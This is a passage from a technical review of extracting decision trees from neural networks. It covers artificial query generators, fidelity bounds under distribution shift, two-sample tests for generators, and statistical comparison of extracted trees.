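3. Go through the features, and with probability p exchange the two examples' values. For a discrete feature, swap them. For a continuous feature, draw each new value from a Gaussian centred on the other example's value. Its standard deviation is the gap between the two values divided by a setting s.
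4. Add the altered copy to the output, and start again with a new copy until there are enough inputs.

If two neighbouring examples have scaled ages of 0.30 and 0.40 and s is 2, the standard deviation is 0.05. The first gets a new age near 0.40 and the second gets one near 0.30.

Born-again trees also exchange values between examples, but they choose the other example at random. MUNGE uses the nearest neighbour, which preserves far more of the links between features. In the earlier data with ten features that are always equal, an example with every feature true has a neighbour with every feature true. All of MUNGE's inputs are therefore possible, compared with about 26% in the born-again trees example. However, MUNGE only copies the data here, as it would with the 600 patients, because each example has an identical neighbour.

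Papamakarios reports that the naive-Bayes estimate underperformed and gives no separate result for independent marginals. A naive-Bayes estimate treats features as independent within each class or cluster, as Bastani and colleagues' mixture does, so the result is a slight reason for caution about that mixture too. But the compressed models were neural networks, not trees. A network adjusts all its weights to the whole sample, whereas a tree divides the sample at each test, so the best generator for one may not be the best for the other.

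Papamakarios ran his own comparison with a more flexible joint model called NADE, which generates the features one at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones. The oracle was an ensemble of 30 networks that recognised handwritten digits, and the student was a single network with a tenth as many hidden units as each network in the ensemble. The table gives the student's percentage accuracy on real test images.

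| Source of inputs | All 60,000 training images available | 10% available |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 97.5 | 94.6 |
| NADE | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Random noise | 92.0 | 85.0 |

Papamakarios trained the student on the same number of inputs from each source, although the real images were repeated many times. NADE made no clear difference when real images were plentiful but added two percentage points when they were scarce, even though it had been trained on the same 10%. This resembles the contrast Craven found between the heart and protein-coding data. NADE's advantage also depended on the training method. When Papamakarios trained the student to match the slopes of the ensemble's output instead of its values, real images gave 96.4% on the reduced data and NADE gave 95.3%.

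### Compressing a forest into one tree

*Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Fusi and Mackey, 2018) includes a comparison with actual trees. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One turns random noise into artificial examples, and the other is trained to distinguish these from real ones. Liu and colleagues generated inputs with a GAN, labeled them with a forest of 500 trees, and trained a single tree to predict the forest's probabilities.

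The table compares this tree with three others. It gives accuracy for the Higgs data (particle detection in physics experiments) and AUC for MAGIC (telescope readings) and Evergreen (web pages). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Data set | Training examples | True classes | Forest's labels, real data | Forest's labels, MUNGE | Forest's labels, GAN | Forest itself |
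|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 1,000 | 56.2% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
| Higgs | 100,000 | 62.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 69.6% | 72.6% |
| MAGIC | 10,000 | 0.785 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.935 |
| Evergreen | 5,000 | 0.731 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.889 |

The paper's text gives 68.5% instead of 69.6% for the GAN on the larger Higgs set, but the order is the same either way.

Relabelling the real data hardly helped on Higgs. A forest usually fits its training examples closely, so its labels for them add little information beyond the true classes. Its labels for new inputs show how it behaves away from those examples. On the other two data sets, relabelling accounted for most of the gain, probably because the forest's probabilities let the tree rank examples instead of scoring each as 0 or 1.

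The artificial data sets were nine times as large as the real ones, so the gap between the real-data and GAN columns reflects both the additional inputs and the use of a GAN. The comparison with MUNGE is fairer, because Liu and colleagues used it to add data in the same way and reported its best result over all the settings they tried. The GAN did better than MUNGE in all four rows, by 0.7 and 4.7 percentage points of accuracy on Higgs and by 0.009 and 0.004 of AUC in the other two.

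These figures don't measure fidelity, but they do limit it, because a tree and the forest must disagree on at least as large a share of examples as the gap between their accuracies. On the larger Higgs set, the tree grown from relabelled real data must disagree with the forest on at least 9.9% of test examples, and the GAN tree on at least 3.0%. The true disagreement could be much higher in both cases. The trees may also have been too large to read. Liu and colleagues kept scikit-learn's default settings, which put no limit on a tree's size, so a tree trained on 900,000 artificial examples could have hundreds of thousands of leaves.

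### Newer generators for tabular data

Later generators could also supply queries. CTGAN is a GAN designed for tables. TVAE learns to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild them, so it can produce new records from random numbers. Diffusion models such as TabDDPM turn random noise into a realistic record in many small steps. Sampling inside a box is harder with these models than with a Gaussian mixture, so a tree-growing program would probably have to use rejection sampling.

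The usual test of such a generator is to train a classifier on its artificial records and measure the classifier's accuracy on real ones. *Trees to Flows and Back* (2026) found that by this test its TREEFLOW generator beat CTGAN, TVAE, TabDDPM and a simpler statistical model on three of five data sets. In *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI* (2023), classifiers trained on real data scored 0.766, compared with 0.741 for CTGAN, 0.735 for TVAE and 0.69 for a Bayesian network.

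That ranking may not hold for tree extraction. The generator in these tests produces each record's class as well as its features, and a classifier trained on wrong classes does badly. In extraction, the oracle supplies the class, so only the generated features matter. The Bayesian network scored highest for statistical resemblance to the real data, at 1.0, compared with 0.995 for CTGAN and 0.987 for TVAE.

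Simple generators sometimes match the data more closely than newer ones. *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) measured how well several methods reproduced the frequency of each category in Adult, a data set of census records. With independent marginals, an average of 0.7% of records would have to change category to match the real frequencies, compared with 8.1% for CTGAN and 10.1% for TVAE. This measure ignores links between features, which independent marginals don't reproduce. But *CTTVAE* (2026) also measured errors in the correlations between features, and SMOTE produced the most realistic records. SMOTE is a simple method that interpolates between neighbouring real examples and, like ANN-DT's sampler, stays close to them.

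A generator can pass the usual evaluation and still blur details that matter for thresholds. In *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), classifiers trained on CTGAN or TVAE records ranked real examples about as well as those trained on real data. On one medical data set they sometimes did better, even though the artificial records had smoothed out much of the variation in density found in the real ones. A tree grown from such records might place some of its tests in gaps where no real patients occur.

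No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated a tabular generator's effect on the fidelity of an extracted tree, though one may exist. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) reports a similar experiment on explanations of individual predictions. It trained small trees with linear equations in their leaves on CTGAN records near the input to be explained, and compared them with LIME, which fits a weighted linear model to uniformly sampled inputs. LIME's model did better on CTGAN's records than the trees did on LIME's inputs, and the paper concludes that CTGAN represents the neighbourhood with less noise. But the two results differed in both the type of model and the test inputs, so either could explain the difference in performance.

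*Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (2020) describes a generator that could be easier to combine with a tree. It starts from real records and uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one feature at a time given all the others. A tree-growing program could start from the real examples at a node and restrict each redraw to values that keep the input on the path to that node. A few rounds of sampling produced the best compressed models. More rounds made the records more varied but less faithful to the real distribution, probably because there was too little data to learn how each feature depends on the rest.

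## Fidelity on shifted inputs

A generator that closely reproduces the training data is most useful if later inputs come from the same source, but often they don't. A hospital may begin to admit different patients, or a second hospital may adopt the network and its tree. After such a distribution shift, the network still gives each input the same class, but some inputs become more common and others rarer. Fidelity falls if the tree and the network disagree on the inputs that become more common.

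### How much disagreement can grow

Let Q be the distribution of the inputs used to grow the tree, P the new distribution, and D the set of inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. Let M be the largest value of p(x)/q(x), the ratio of an input's probability under P to its probability under Q. Summing over the inputs in D gives

P(D) = Σ p(x) = Σ (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) ≤ M Σ q(x) = M Q(D)

Disagreement under P is therefore at most M times disagreement under Q. For example, if no input is more than twice as common under P as under Q, a tree that disagrees with the network on 3% of inputs under Q will disagree on at most 6% under P. The same argument works for continuous features, using densities and integrals.

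The bound is often too loose to use. For the ten features that are always equal, each of the two real inputs has probability 1/2 in the real data but 1/1,024 under independent sampling, so M is 512. To guarantee 90% fidelity on real inputs, disagreement on artificial inputs would have to be below 0.02%. Each of the 1,024 possible inputs makes up about 0.1% of the artificial inputs, so the tree would have to match the network on all of them.

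Growing the tree from real inputs alone gives no guarantee for new combinations, because any combination missing from Q has q(x) = 0, which makes M infinite if that combination occurs. With independent sampling, M can't exceed 1,024 for these ten features, whatever the new distribution is. Artificial inputs can therefore make M finite, though it is usually still large.

Real populations can also differ by large ratios. Bastani and colleagues compared patients from two healthcare providers and found that 1% at the first and 10% at the second had a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose. M is at least as large as the ratio for any group of patients, so here it is at least 10. A tree that disagrees with its oracle on 5% of the first provider's patients could disagree on half of the second's. For mixed hyperlipidemia, a cholesterol disorder, the shares were 2% and 19%. If the two diagnoses were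 independent at both providers, patients with both would be 95 times as common at the second. Bastani and colleagues grew a separate tree from a separate forest for each provider, and they don't report how either tree performed on the other provider's patients.

A different bound limits the change in fidelity directly. If the best possible classifier for telling old inputs from new ones is wrong on a share e of an equal mix of the two, fidelity can change by at most 1 − 2e. When e is 45%, that is ten percentage points. A classifier trained on real data may make more errors than the best possible one, so in practice this gives an estimate instead of a guarantee. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a related estimate for models that describe image networks through human-readable concepts, and found a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors after a shift.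 For the ten equal features, this bound is no better than the first, because it allows a change of 99.8 points.

A tree that matches the network on every possible input needs no bound. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes such models from those that match only on a finite set of points. A more modest aim is to prove that individual rules hold for all inputs, and *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) classifies types of rules by how hard such proofs are to compute. TREPAN only samples inputs, so it can't prove that the whole tree matches the network or that individual rules hold for all inputs.

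### New combinations and new values

Shifted data can contain familiar values in new combinations, or values outside the range of the old data. Artificial inputs are much more likely to help with new combinations than with out-of-range values.

The earlier data set of 600 patients illustrates both. Age and blood pressure run from 0.1 to 0.9, young patients always have low blood pressure, and old patients always have high blood pressure. Suppose the network ignores age and returns "yes" when blood pressure is between 0.5 and 1.2. The upper limit is an accident of training, since no patient had a value anywhere near it. One tree tests whether age is above 0.5, and another tests whether blood pressure is above 0.5. Their fidelity depends on who the patients are:

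| Patients | Tree that tests age | Tree that tests blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The original 600 | 100% | 100% |
| The same values, but age and blood pressure are independent | 50% | 100% |
| One in five is an old patient with a blood pressure of 1.3, and the rest are like the original 600 | 80% | 80% |

On the original patients, the two tests have the same information gain, so a program without artificial inputs could choose either. With a minimum sample of 10,000, TREPAN adds 9,400 artificial patients at the root, whose age and blood pressure are independent. The age test agrees with the network on only 53% of this larger sample, and the blood-pressure test agrees on all of it. TREPAN therefore chooses the blood-pressure test, which gives a tree that also works for the second group.

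TREPAN fails on the third. With 600 patients, the kernels are 0.04 wide, so a blood pressure of 1.2 is more than seven kernel widths above the highest observed value, and TREPAN will almost never draw one that high. Even if it did, it couldn't place a threshold above 0.9, because it takes its thresholds from midpoints between real examples.

TREPAN's local models can also leave out feature combinations that are absent from the training data. Suppose the network returns "yes" if either age or blood pressure is above 0.5, all the young patients in the training data have low blood pressure, and TREPAN uses single-feature tests. After a split on age, the local model for young patients generates only low blood pressures. The network returns "no" for all of them, so TREPAN makes the node a leaf, and the tree wrongly returns "no" for young patients with high blood pressure. With the root's marginals,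 half of the artificial patients at that node would have high blood pressure, and TREPAN would add the missing test. A joint model that had learned the link between the features would not generate these patients even at the root. A more realistic generator can therefore improve fidelity on held-out data but reduce it after a shift.

### The elevator experiment

In one experiment, Craven tested an extracted tree on shifted data. Crites and Barto had trained a network to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. Whenever an elevator could stop at a floor, the network estimated the long-term value of stopping and of continuing, and chose the action with the higher estimate. Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with downward traffic only and recorded 16,623 states and the network's choice in each. TREPAN used these records to grow a tree with four internal nodes and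 14 conditions.

He then ran the network for another 30 hours under each of three traffic profiles. Fidelity was slightly higher than before the shift. The tree agreed with the network in 89.4% of states with downward traffic, 90.8% with traffic in both directions, and 91.9% when there was twice as much upward traffic.

The experiment gives little reason to credit the artificial inputs, because Craven didn't grow a tree without them for comparison and they made up little of the sample near the top of the tree. After he held back a tenth of the states for validation, about 15,000 remained, as many as in the protein-coding data, so TREPAN again drew no artificial inputs at the root.

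The fidelity figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the network output each action. If it predicted "continue" in 90% of states, a single-leaf tree that always predicts "continue" would have 90% fidelity. Craven doesn't give these shares or the fidelity of a constant prediction.

Fidelity may have increased only because the new traffic produced more easy decisions. For downward traffic, Craven found that nearly all disagreements between the tree and the network occurred where the network gave stopping and continuing almost the same value. If such near-ties were rarer under the other profiles, fidelity would rise without the tree describing the network any better.

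### Shifts that the tree causes

In Craven's experiment the network controlled the elevators throughout. If the tree had controlled them, each disagreement with the network could have led to a state the network would have avoided, where further disagreements might have been more likely. A tree used as a controller can therefore shift the distribution of its own inputs.

The clearest sign that artificial inputs help with fidelity on shifted inputs comes from the pole-balancing task in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*. Bastani and colleagues compared two 31-node trees, one grown by sampling from their Gaussian mixture and the other grown by CART from only the recorded states, labelled by the controller.

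| | Agreement with the controller on test states | Reward when in control |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller | – | 200.0 |
| Tree with artificial inputs | 86.8% | 190.0 |
| Tree without them | 83.8% | 35.6 |

The trees differed by three percentage points in fidelity but more than fivefold in reward. The tree trained without artificial inputs had only 100 recorded states to learn from, which probably left much of the state space uncovered. However, this is only one task, and reward doesn't measure fidelity, since a tree can balance the pole while choosing different actions from the controller. Bastani and colleagues don't report how often each tree agreed with the controller in the states that tree reached.

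With a simulator, a program can collect exactly those states. VIPER, the algorithm in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), works as follows, leaving out some details:

1. Run the network as the controller and record the states and its actions.
2. Grow a tree from all the states recorded so far.
3. Let the tree take control, record the states it reaches, and have the network label them.
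4. Add these to the data and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, so it would give little weight to near-ties like those in the elevator data. Its queries need no instance model because the simulator supplies realistic states from the shifted distribution, but a hospital can't simulate its future patients this way.

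### Preparing for the worst case

When the shift is unknown, one can try to build a description that holds up under a whole range of shifts. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, proposed a method called ROPE that does this. Let B be the oracle and E the description. An ordinary method minimises the share of inputs on which E(x) ≠ B(x). ROPE allows each input to move by a small amount δ and minimises

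the average over x of max_δ loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

The loss measures disagreement between the tree and the network. A permitted move changes no feature by more than a set amount, and its changes add up to no more than another set amount. Because the worst move can differ from input to input, the average worst-case disagreement is at least as high as the average disagreement after applying any single permitted move to all inputs.

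For example, suppose the oracle tests whether blood pressure is above 0.5 and the description tests whether age is above 0.5. Both output "yes" for a patient with 0.55 on each feature. If blood pressure falls by 0.1, the oracle's output changes to "no" and the description's doesn't, so ROPE counts an error. But the method needs either data near the boundary or large moves. Among the 600 patients, the nearest blood pressures to 0.5 are 0.3 and 0.7, so moving blood pressure by less than 0.2 wouldn't change the oracle's output for any of them.

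For rule sets, ROPE tests a random sample of shifts and uses a shortcut that can penalise correct rules. It checks whether a rule covers the original input, but not whether it still covers the shifted copy. For example, suppose the rule "if blood pressure is above 0.5, then yes" matches the oracle exactly. When a patient at 0.55 is shifted to 0.45, the oracle classifies the copy as "no", and ROPE counts this against the rule even though the rule no longer applies. A tree-growing program could avoid this by sending each shifted copy down the tree.

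Lakkaraju and colleagues built descriptions from one population and tested them on another. The bail data came from courts in two states, the school data from two districts, and the health data from two Californian counties. They compared ROPE with LIME, SHAP (which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction) and MUSE, which builds one global set of if-then rules from the training data. For LIME and SHAP, they combined explanations of several representative inputs. The table gives each method's percentage fidelity to a five-layer network, first on the original population and then on the new one.

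| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79 → 64 | 68 → 57 | 81 → 69 |
| SHAP | 76 → 66 | 67 → 59 | 83 → 68 |
| MUSE | 75 → 59 | 66 → 51 | 79 → 61 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64 → 61 | 65 → 63 | 73 → 69 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82 → 77 | 73 → 71 | 84 → 78 |

The comparison between MUSE and the single ROPE rule set is the most relevant to extracted trees, since both methods produce one global set of rules. MUSE was 1 to 11 points more faithful on the original population and 2 to 12 points less faithful on the new one. ROPE queries the oracle about shifted inputs and MUSE doesn't, so artificial inputs may have helped ROPE. Its optimisation for the worst case is probably also part of the explanation, because LIME and SHAP use artificial inputs too and still lost 8 to 15 points.

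A method whose fidelity drops only slightly on shifted inputs can still have low fidelity. On the new populations, the single rule set scored five points below SHAP on bail, four above it on school and about the same as LIME on health. It did better with a support vector machine as the oracle, beating LIME and SHAP by at least seven points on all three data sets. The version with several rule sets was the most faithful in every column, but it is longer than a single rule set.

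The "original" figures were also measured on the data used to build the descriptions, so some of each drop could be ordinary overfitting. A held-out sample from the same state or county would have revealed this.

### Later patients and extreme values

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested formulas that imitate prediction models on patients from a later period. Liu and Yang trained the models on 11,749 people who entered a stroke trial up to March 1995. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, then queried each model and wrote a formula to imitate it, without seeing any patient records. On the 7,686 patients who joined over the next 14 months, these formulas explained 97.6% of the variance in the models' outputs. Formulas fitted to the inputs of the earlier patients explained 95.9%.

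This is good evidence that queries alone can produce a description that works for real patients. It is weaker evidence that queries work better than real inputs, because the language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the others. The shift was probably mild, since both groups came from the same trial. Liu and Yang don't give a score for unseen patients from the earlier period, so the effect of the shift is unknown.

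Values outside the old range can be more damaging. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula explained about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions within that range and about the same in the top tenth of incomes, but only 29% in the bottom tenth. Part of that drop could come from the measure, because the same absolute error is a larger share of the variance when the network's predictions vary less.

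In the top tenth, the network's own typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, and the formula predicted prices more accurately than the network. Fidelity can therefore stay stable after a shift even though the network has become less accurate.

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, also reserved extreme values for testing. They evolved rule sets to imitate networks trained on medical data, using either the original inputs or an equal number of artificial inputs drawn uniformly from each feature's range. They report that performance was only slightly worse with the artificial inputs, and that rule sets sometimes did better than the network on the extreme data. If that means higher accuracy, the rule sets must have disagreed with the network there.

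A tree can also help explain how a network's predictions change between two populations, as in *ShapShift* (2026). Suppose a tree has two leaves, where the network's average outputs are 0.1 and 0.7, and the second leaf's share of inputs rises from 20% to 40%. That shift alone would raise the overall average from 0.22 to 0.34. If the average actually rises to 0.42, the other 0.08 must come from changes within the leaves, which the tree doesn't explain. A large remainder suggests that the leaves group together inputs that the network treats differently.

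None of these studies compares trees grown with and without artificial inputs on data from another site or period. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison as of October 2026, though one may exist.

### Whether unlikely inputs are worth the nodes

A small tree has few nodes, so each node that describes how the network treats improbable inputs leaves one fewer for the inputs users will meet. Craven designed the instance model for this reason, and his ablation with uniform sampling partly supports his reasoning.

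Suppose the tree has room for only one test. Test A gives 95% fidelity on real inputs and 60% on a broad distribution that includes many unusual ones. Test B gives 85% and 90%. If half the sample comes from each distribution, B looks better, at 87.5% against 77.5%. A user whose inputs never change would lose ten points of fidelity by choosing B. B is the better choice only if more than a quarter of future inputs will come from the broad distribution.

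But a program can draw less than half its sample from the broad distribution. If it draws a share λ from there and the rest from the real distribution, M is at most 1/(1 − λ) for real inputs and 1/λ for the broad ones. With λ = 10%, a tree that disagrees with the network on 2% of the mixture will disagree on at most 2.2% of real inputs and 20% of the broad ones. This gives only weak protection against a shift, but it barely loosens the bound on real inputs, where the tree is most often used. It is hard, however, to get a small tree's disagreement on the mixture down to 2%.

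The objection is also weaker when the purpose is to find faults in the network. Lakkaraju and colleagues mention a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were unlikely to die, a pattern that could fail if the population changed. Bastani and colleagues' pole-balancing tree depended on the cart's position, which shouldn't matter. They suggest that position and velocity were so closely correlated in the simulation that the controller could use either. The same correlation makes it hard to tell from the tree which one the controller used, but queries that vary the two separately would show which it was.

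None of this justifies querying the network about retired children, because no such patients exist. Queries about young patients with high blood pressure are more reasonable, because such patients could still arrive even though the 600 records include none.

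## Choosing a query source and testing the extracted tree

When extracting a tree, it helps to look first for real inputs without labels, because the network can label them. A hospital might have confirmed diagnoses for only 245 patients but complete records for 2,000 others. Those records preserve the links between features that instance models often miss. The hospital could set aside 500 of them for testing and use the other 1,500 as queries alongside the original 245. After five even splits, each node would have about 55 real patients, compared with about eight if the hospital used only the original 245.

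### Using the inputs to be predicted

Sometimes the unlabelled inputs are the ones the user wants to classify. Johansson, Löfström and colleagues (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Opaque Models*, extracted rules from only these inputs and an opaque model's predictions for them. On 17 data sets, these rules were more compact and significantly more accurate than those the same algorithm extracted from the training data.

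In *Evolving decision trees using oracle guides*, Johansson and Niklasson (2009) used an ensemble of neural networks to label training and test inputs. They tried seven ways of combining these labeled inputs with the ordinary training data, and used genetic programming to grow trees from each combination. On 26 data sets, trees grown from ordinary training data alone had the lowest test accuracy of any setup, although only two setups were significantly better.

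In what later papers call oracle coaching, one trains an accurate model, has it label the inputs to be predicted, and trains a readable model on those labelled inputs. Johansson, Sönströd and Löfström (2010), in *Oracle Coached Decision Trees and Lists*, found that this improved accuracy for every pairing of oracle and readable model they tried. On 30 data sets, Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2012) got significantly better results by adding the original training data than by using the newly labelled inputs alone. Johansson, Sönströd and Löfström (2011), in *One Tree to Explain Them All*, found that single trees were as accurate as a random forest on the inputs to be predicted, and that most of the trees were compact.

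These results concern accuracy, not fidelity. A tree can be as accurate as its oracle but often disagree with it if the two make different mistakes. In their 2012 analysis, Johansson and colleagues concluded that a better oracle would improve the readable models more than higher fidelity would.

An extracted tree's fidelity on the inputs used to grow it is a training score, so it is a poor guide to how closely the tree will match the network on new patients. The hospital should therefore keep 500 records out of the extraction and use them to test the tree.

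If there are no unlabelled inputs, relabelling the training examples can still help. *Accurate and interpretable regression trees using oracle coaching* (Johansson, Sonstrod and Konig, 2014) tested two ways of doing this on 32 data sets: replacing the training targets with an oracle's predictions, or adding a second copy of the data labelled with those predictions. The resulting trees were significantly more accurate, more compact or both.

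### Telling artificial inputs from real ones

If real inputs are too scarce, the next step is to generate artificial ones and check how realistic they are. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a test that works for any generator:

1. Take real inputs that played no part in fitting the generator, and generate an equal number of artificial ones.
2. Mix them, record which are which, and divide the mixture into a training part and a test part.
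3. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real inputs from artificial ones.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part. If the two sources have the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test inputs.

With 400 test inputs the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54.1% is significant at the 5% level.

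In the earlier hospital example, independent marginals make 6% of the artificial patients retired children and 56% adults who are not retired. Among real patients, the figures are 0% and 50%. The best possible classifier for telling artificial patients from real ones labels both groups "artificial" and everyone else "real", which gives an accuracy of (0.62 + 0.50)/2 = 56%. The bound on distribution shift in the previous section then limits the difference between a tree's fidelity on artificial patients and its fidelity on real ones to 12 percentage points.

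A small test can easily miss a flaw of this size. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the approximate chance of a significant result at the 5% level is

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²))

For ε = 0.06, this is 78% with 400 test inputs but only 22% with 54. Craven's validation set for the heart data had about 27 patients, enough for a test with 54 inputs, so passing it would provide little reassurance.

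When the classifier succeeds, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest finding out why by looking at the inputs it classifies most confidently and the features it relies on most. A small decision tree is convenient for this, because a branch that labels retired children as artificial shows what is wrong. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023) tested generators of particle-physics data and found the best one's output almost impossible to distinguish from the reference simulation. The remaining difference was in rare, extreme events.

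Some differences between real and artificial patients are harmless. If doctors round blood pressure to the nearest ten and the generator doesn't, a classifier can spot almost every artificial patient, but a reading of 133.7 instead of 130 will hardly affect the tree. Rounding the artificial values the same way before the test keeps this difference from hiding more serious ones.

Passing doesn't prove that a generator is useful either, because one that only returned the training examples would pass without adding any new inputs.

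### Growing a tree from each source

The classifier test measures how realistic the queries are, but the aim is a tree that is faithful to the network. Ghose and Ravindran (2019) proposed using an oracle to choose which data a small model trains on, so the most realistic sample isn't necessarily the best one for a small tree. The only way to find out which source is best is to grow trees from several and compare their fidelity.

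| Source of inputs | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Real inputs only, with the network's labels | How faithful a tree can be without artificial inputs |
| Real inputs plus uniform samples | Whether broad coverage helps |
| Real inputs plus independent marginals | Whether TREPAN's default model helps |
| Real inputs plus a joint model, such as a Gaussian mixture | Whether it helps to model links between features |

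The three trees that use artificial inputs should all use the same number at each node. All four trees should have the same number of nodes and, if they use m-of-n tests, about the same number of conditions. Settings such as significance levels need separate tuning for each source, because a check suited to 10,000 inputs can be too strict for 200. That tuning requires validation data separate from the real inputs used for the final fidelity scores.

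Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, made this kind of comparison on 30 data sets, with 100 or 400 training examples each. Only three of the 21 earlier methods they reviewed had originally been compared with another extraction method. Their query sources included all four in the table and unlabelled real data. When they limited the size of the readable models, most generators from earlier extraction methods did not improve accuracy on average. Some generators new to rule extraction did, and these were also competitive for explaining the opaque model.

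The tree grown from real inputs alone is the natural choice if it does as well as the others, since it needs no generator. If it does better than they do, the artificial inputs are probably misleading, as Craven concluded for his telephone data.

### Comparing two trees on the same inputs

Suppose the hospital tests two of its trees on the 500 records it set aside. Tree A disagrees with the network on 40 of them and tree B on 55, so their fidelities are 92% and 89%. Because both trees classify the same patients, the comparison should use the pairs of results:

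| | B agrees with the network | B disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| A agrees with the network | 435 | 25 |
| A disagrees | 10 | 30 |

The 435 patients on whom both trees agree with the network and the 30 on whom both disagree don't help to tell the trees apart. McNemar's test uses only the other 35. If the trees were equally faithful, each of these patients would be equally likely to count against A or B. With a correction for using a continuous distribution to approximate whole-number counts, the statistic is

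(|10 − 25| − 1)² / (10 + 25) = 196/35 = 5.6

Under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, this gives p ≈ 0.02. The estimated difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 5.3.

A test that treated the results as coming from two separate groups of 500 patients would give p ≈ 0.11 and fail to detect the difference. The result also depends on how many disagreements the trees have in common. If they had none in common, the same totals of 40 and 55 would give a statistic of 14²/95 = 2.1 and p ≈ 0.15.

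Comparing several trees also requires correcting the significance level. If the hospital compares each of three trees with the one grown from real inputs alone, the Bonferroni level is 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, so the p-value of 0.018 is slightly too high to be significant.

A fidelity score is an average, and *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (2022) points out that it doesn't show whether a tree will match the opaque model on a particular input. A method from *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) could help find inputs where the match is poor. It keeps the real inputs, draws a second set of labels from a classifier's predicted probabilities, and trains another model to tell the real labels from the drawn ones. For an extracted tree, one could use the network's classes as the real labels and draw the others from the class frequencies at the tree's leaves.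 The tree probably describes the network poorly wherever the trained model can tell the two sets of labels apart.

### Why a constant prediction belongs in the comparison

As in the elevator experiment, a fidelity score is hard to judge without the score of a constant prediction. Suppose the network classifies 450 of the 500 patients as "no" (no disease) and 50 as "yes". A single leaf that always predicts "no" would have 90% fidelity, so tree A's 92% is only two points better, and tree B's 89% is worse. But overall fidelity can also hide what a tree does well. Suppose the disagreements fall as follows.

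| | Overall fidelity | Fidelity when the network says "no" | Fidelity when it says "yes" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tree A | 92% | 97.8% | 40% | 68.9% |
| Tree B | 89% | 92.2% | 60% | 76.1% |

Tree A matches the network on 20 of the 50 "yes" patients and tree B on 30. Someone who wants to know when the network predicts disease would learn more from tree B, although its overall fidelity is lower than the constant prediction's.

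McNemar's test can also compare a tree with the constant prediction "no". For 30 patients, only one of the two matches the network: tree A for 20 and the constant for ten. The statistic is 9²/30 = 2.7 and p ≈ 0.10, so even the more faithful tree isn't significantly better than a single leaf.

### When repeated draws give different trees

A program that draws new artificial inputs each time it runs may grow a different tree each time, even if the network and settings stay the same. Among the 600 patients described earlier, age and blood pressure are always both low or both high. Suppose the network returns "yes" for high blood pressure. In samples from a good joint model, age and blood pressure separate the classes almost equally well, so a few inputs can determine which feature the tree tests. A tree that tests age and a tree that tests blood pressure both have nearly perfect fidelity on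 such patients, but a reader would conclude from the first that the network uses age and from the second that it uses blood pressure.

McNemar's test can't detect this problem because it compares two finished trees. A simple check is to repeat each extraction 20 times with new artificial inputs and record both the range of fidelity and how often each splitting test appears near the root.

How much instability matters depends on the tree's purpose. If the tree will replace the network, it correctly shows how the tree itself makes predictions, even if chance helped shape it. But if a reader wants to use the tree to learn how the network works, a test that appears in only one of 20 runs is poor evidence.

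### Choosing enough inputs for a split to recur

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, choose the number of artificial inputs at each node so that a new sample would probably lead to the same split. Their method works like this:

1. Pick training examples that reach the node, add a little random noise, keep the results that still reach the node, and have the oracle label them.
2. Find the split with the largest drop in Gini impurity. As in TREPAN, the candidate thresholds come from the real examples.
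3. For each rival split, estimate the chance that it would win on a new sample of the same size.
4. Add up these chances. If the total is below a chosen level α, make the split. Otherwise, draw more inputs and repeat, up to a fixed maximum.

Let d be the best split's lead over a rival, and let σ/√n be the standard error of d. The chance that a new sample reverses the order is approximately

p = 1 − Φ(d√n / (σ√2))

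The √2 is needed because chance affects both the current sample and the new one. If p is too high, the required sample size is

n′ = n (z_α / z_p)²

where z_α and z_p are the normal cut-offs for α and p.

For example, suppose there is one rival and the lead is d = 0.01, with σ = 0.3 and n = 1,000. The chance of a reversal is 23%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 2,960 inputs. If the lead is 0.001, it takes about 296,000. If there is an exact tie, no sample is large enough, so the method needs a limit on the number of inputs.

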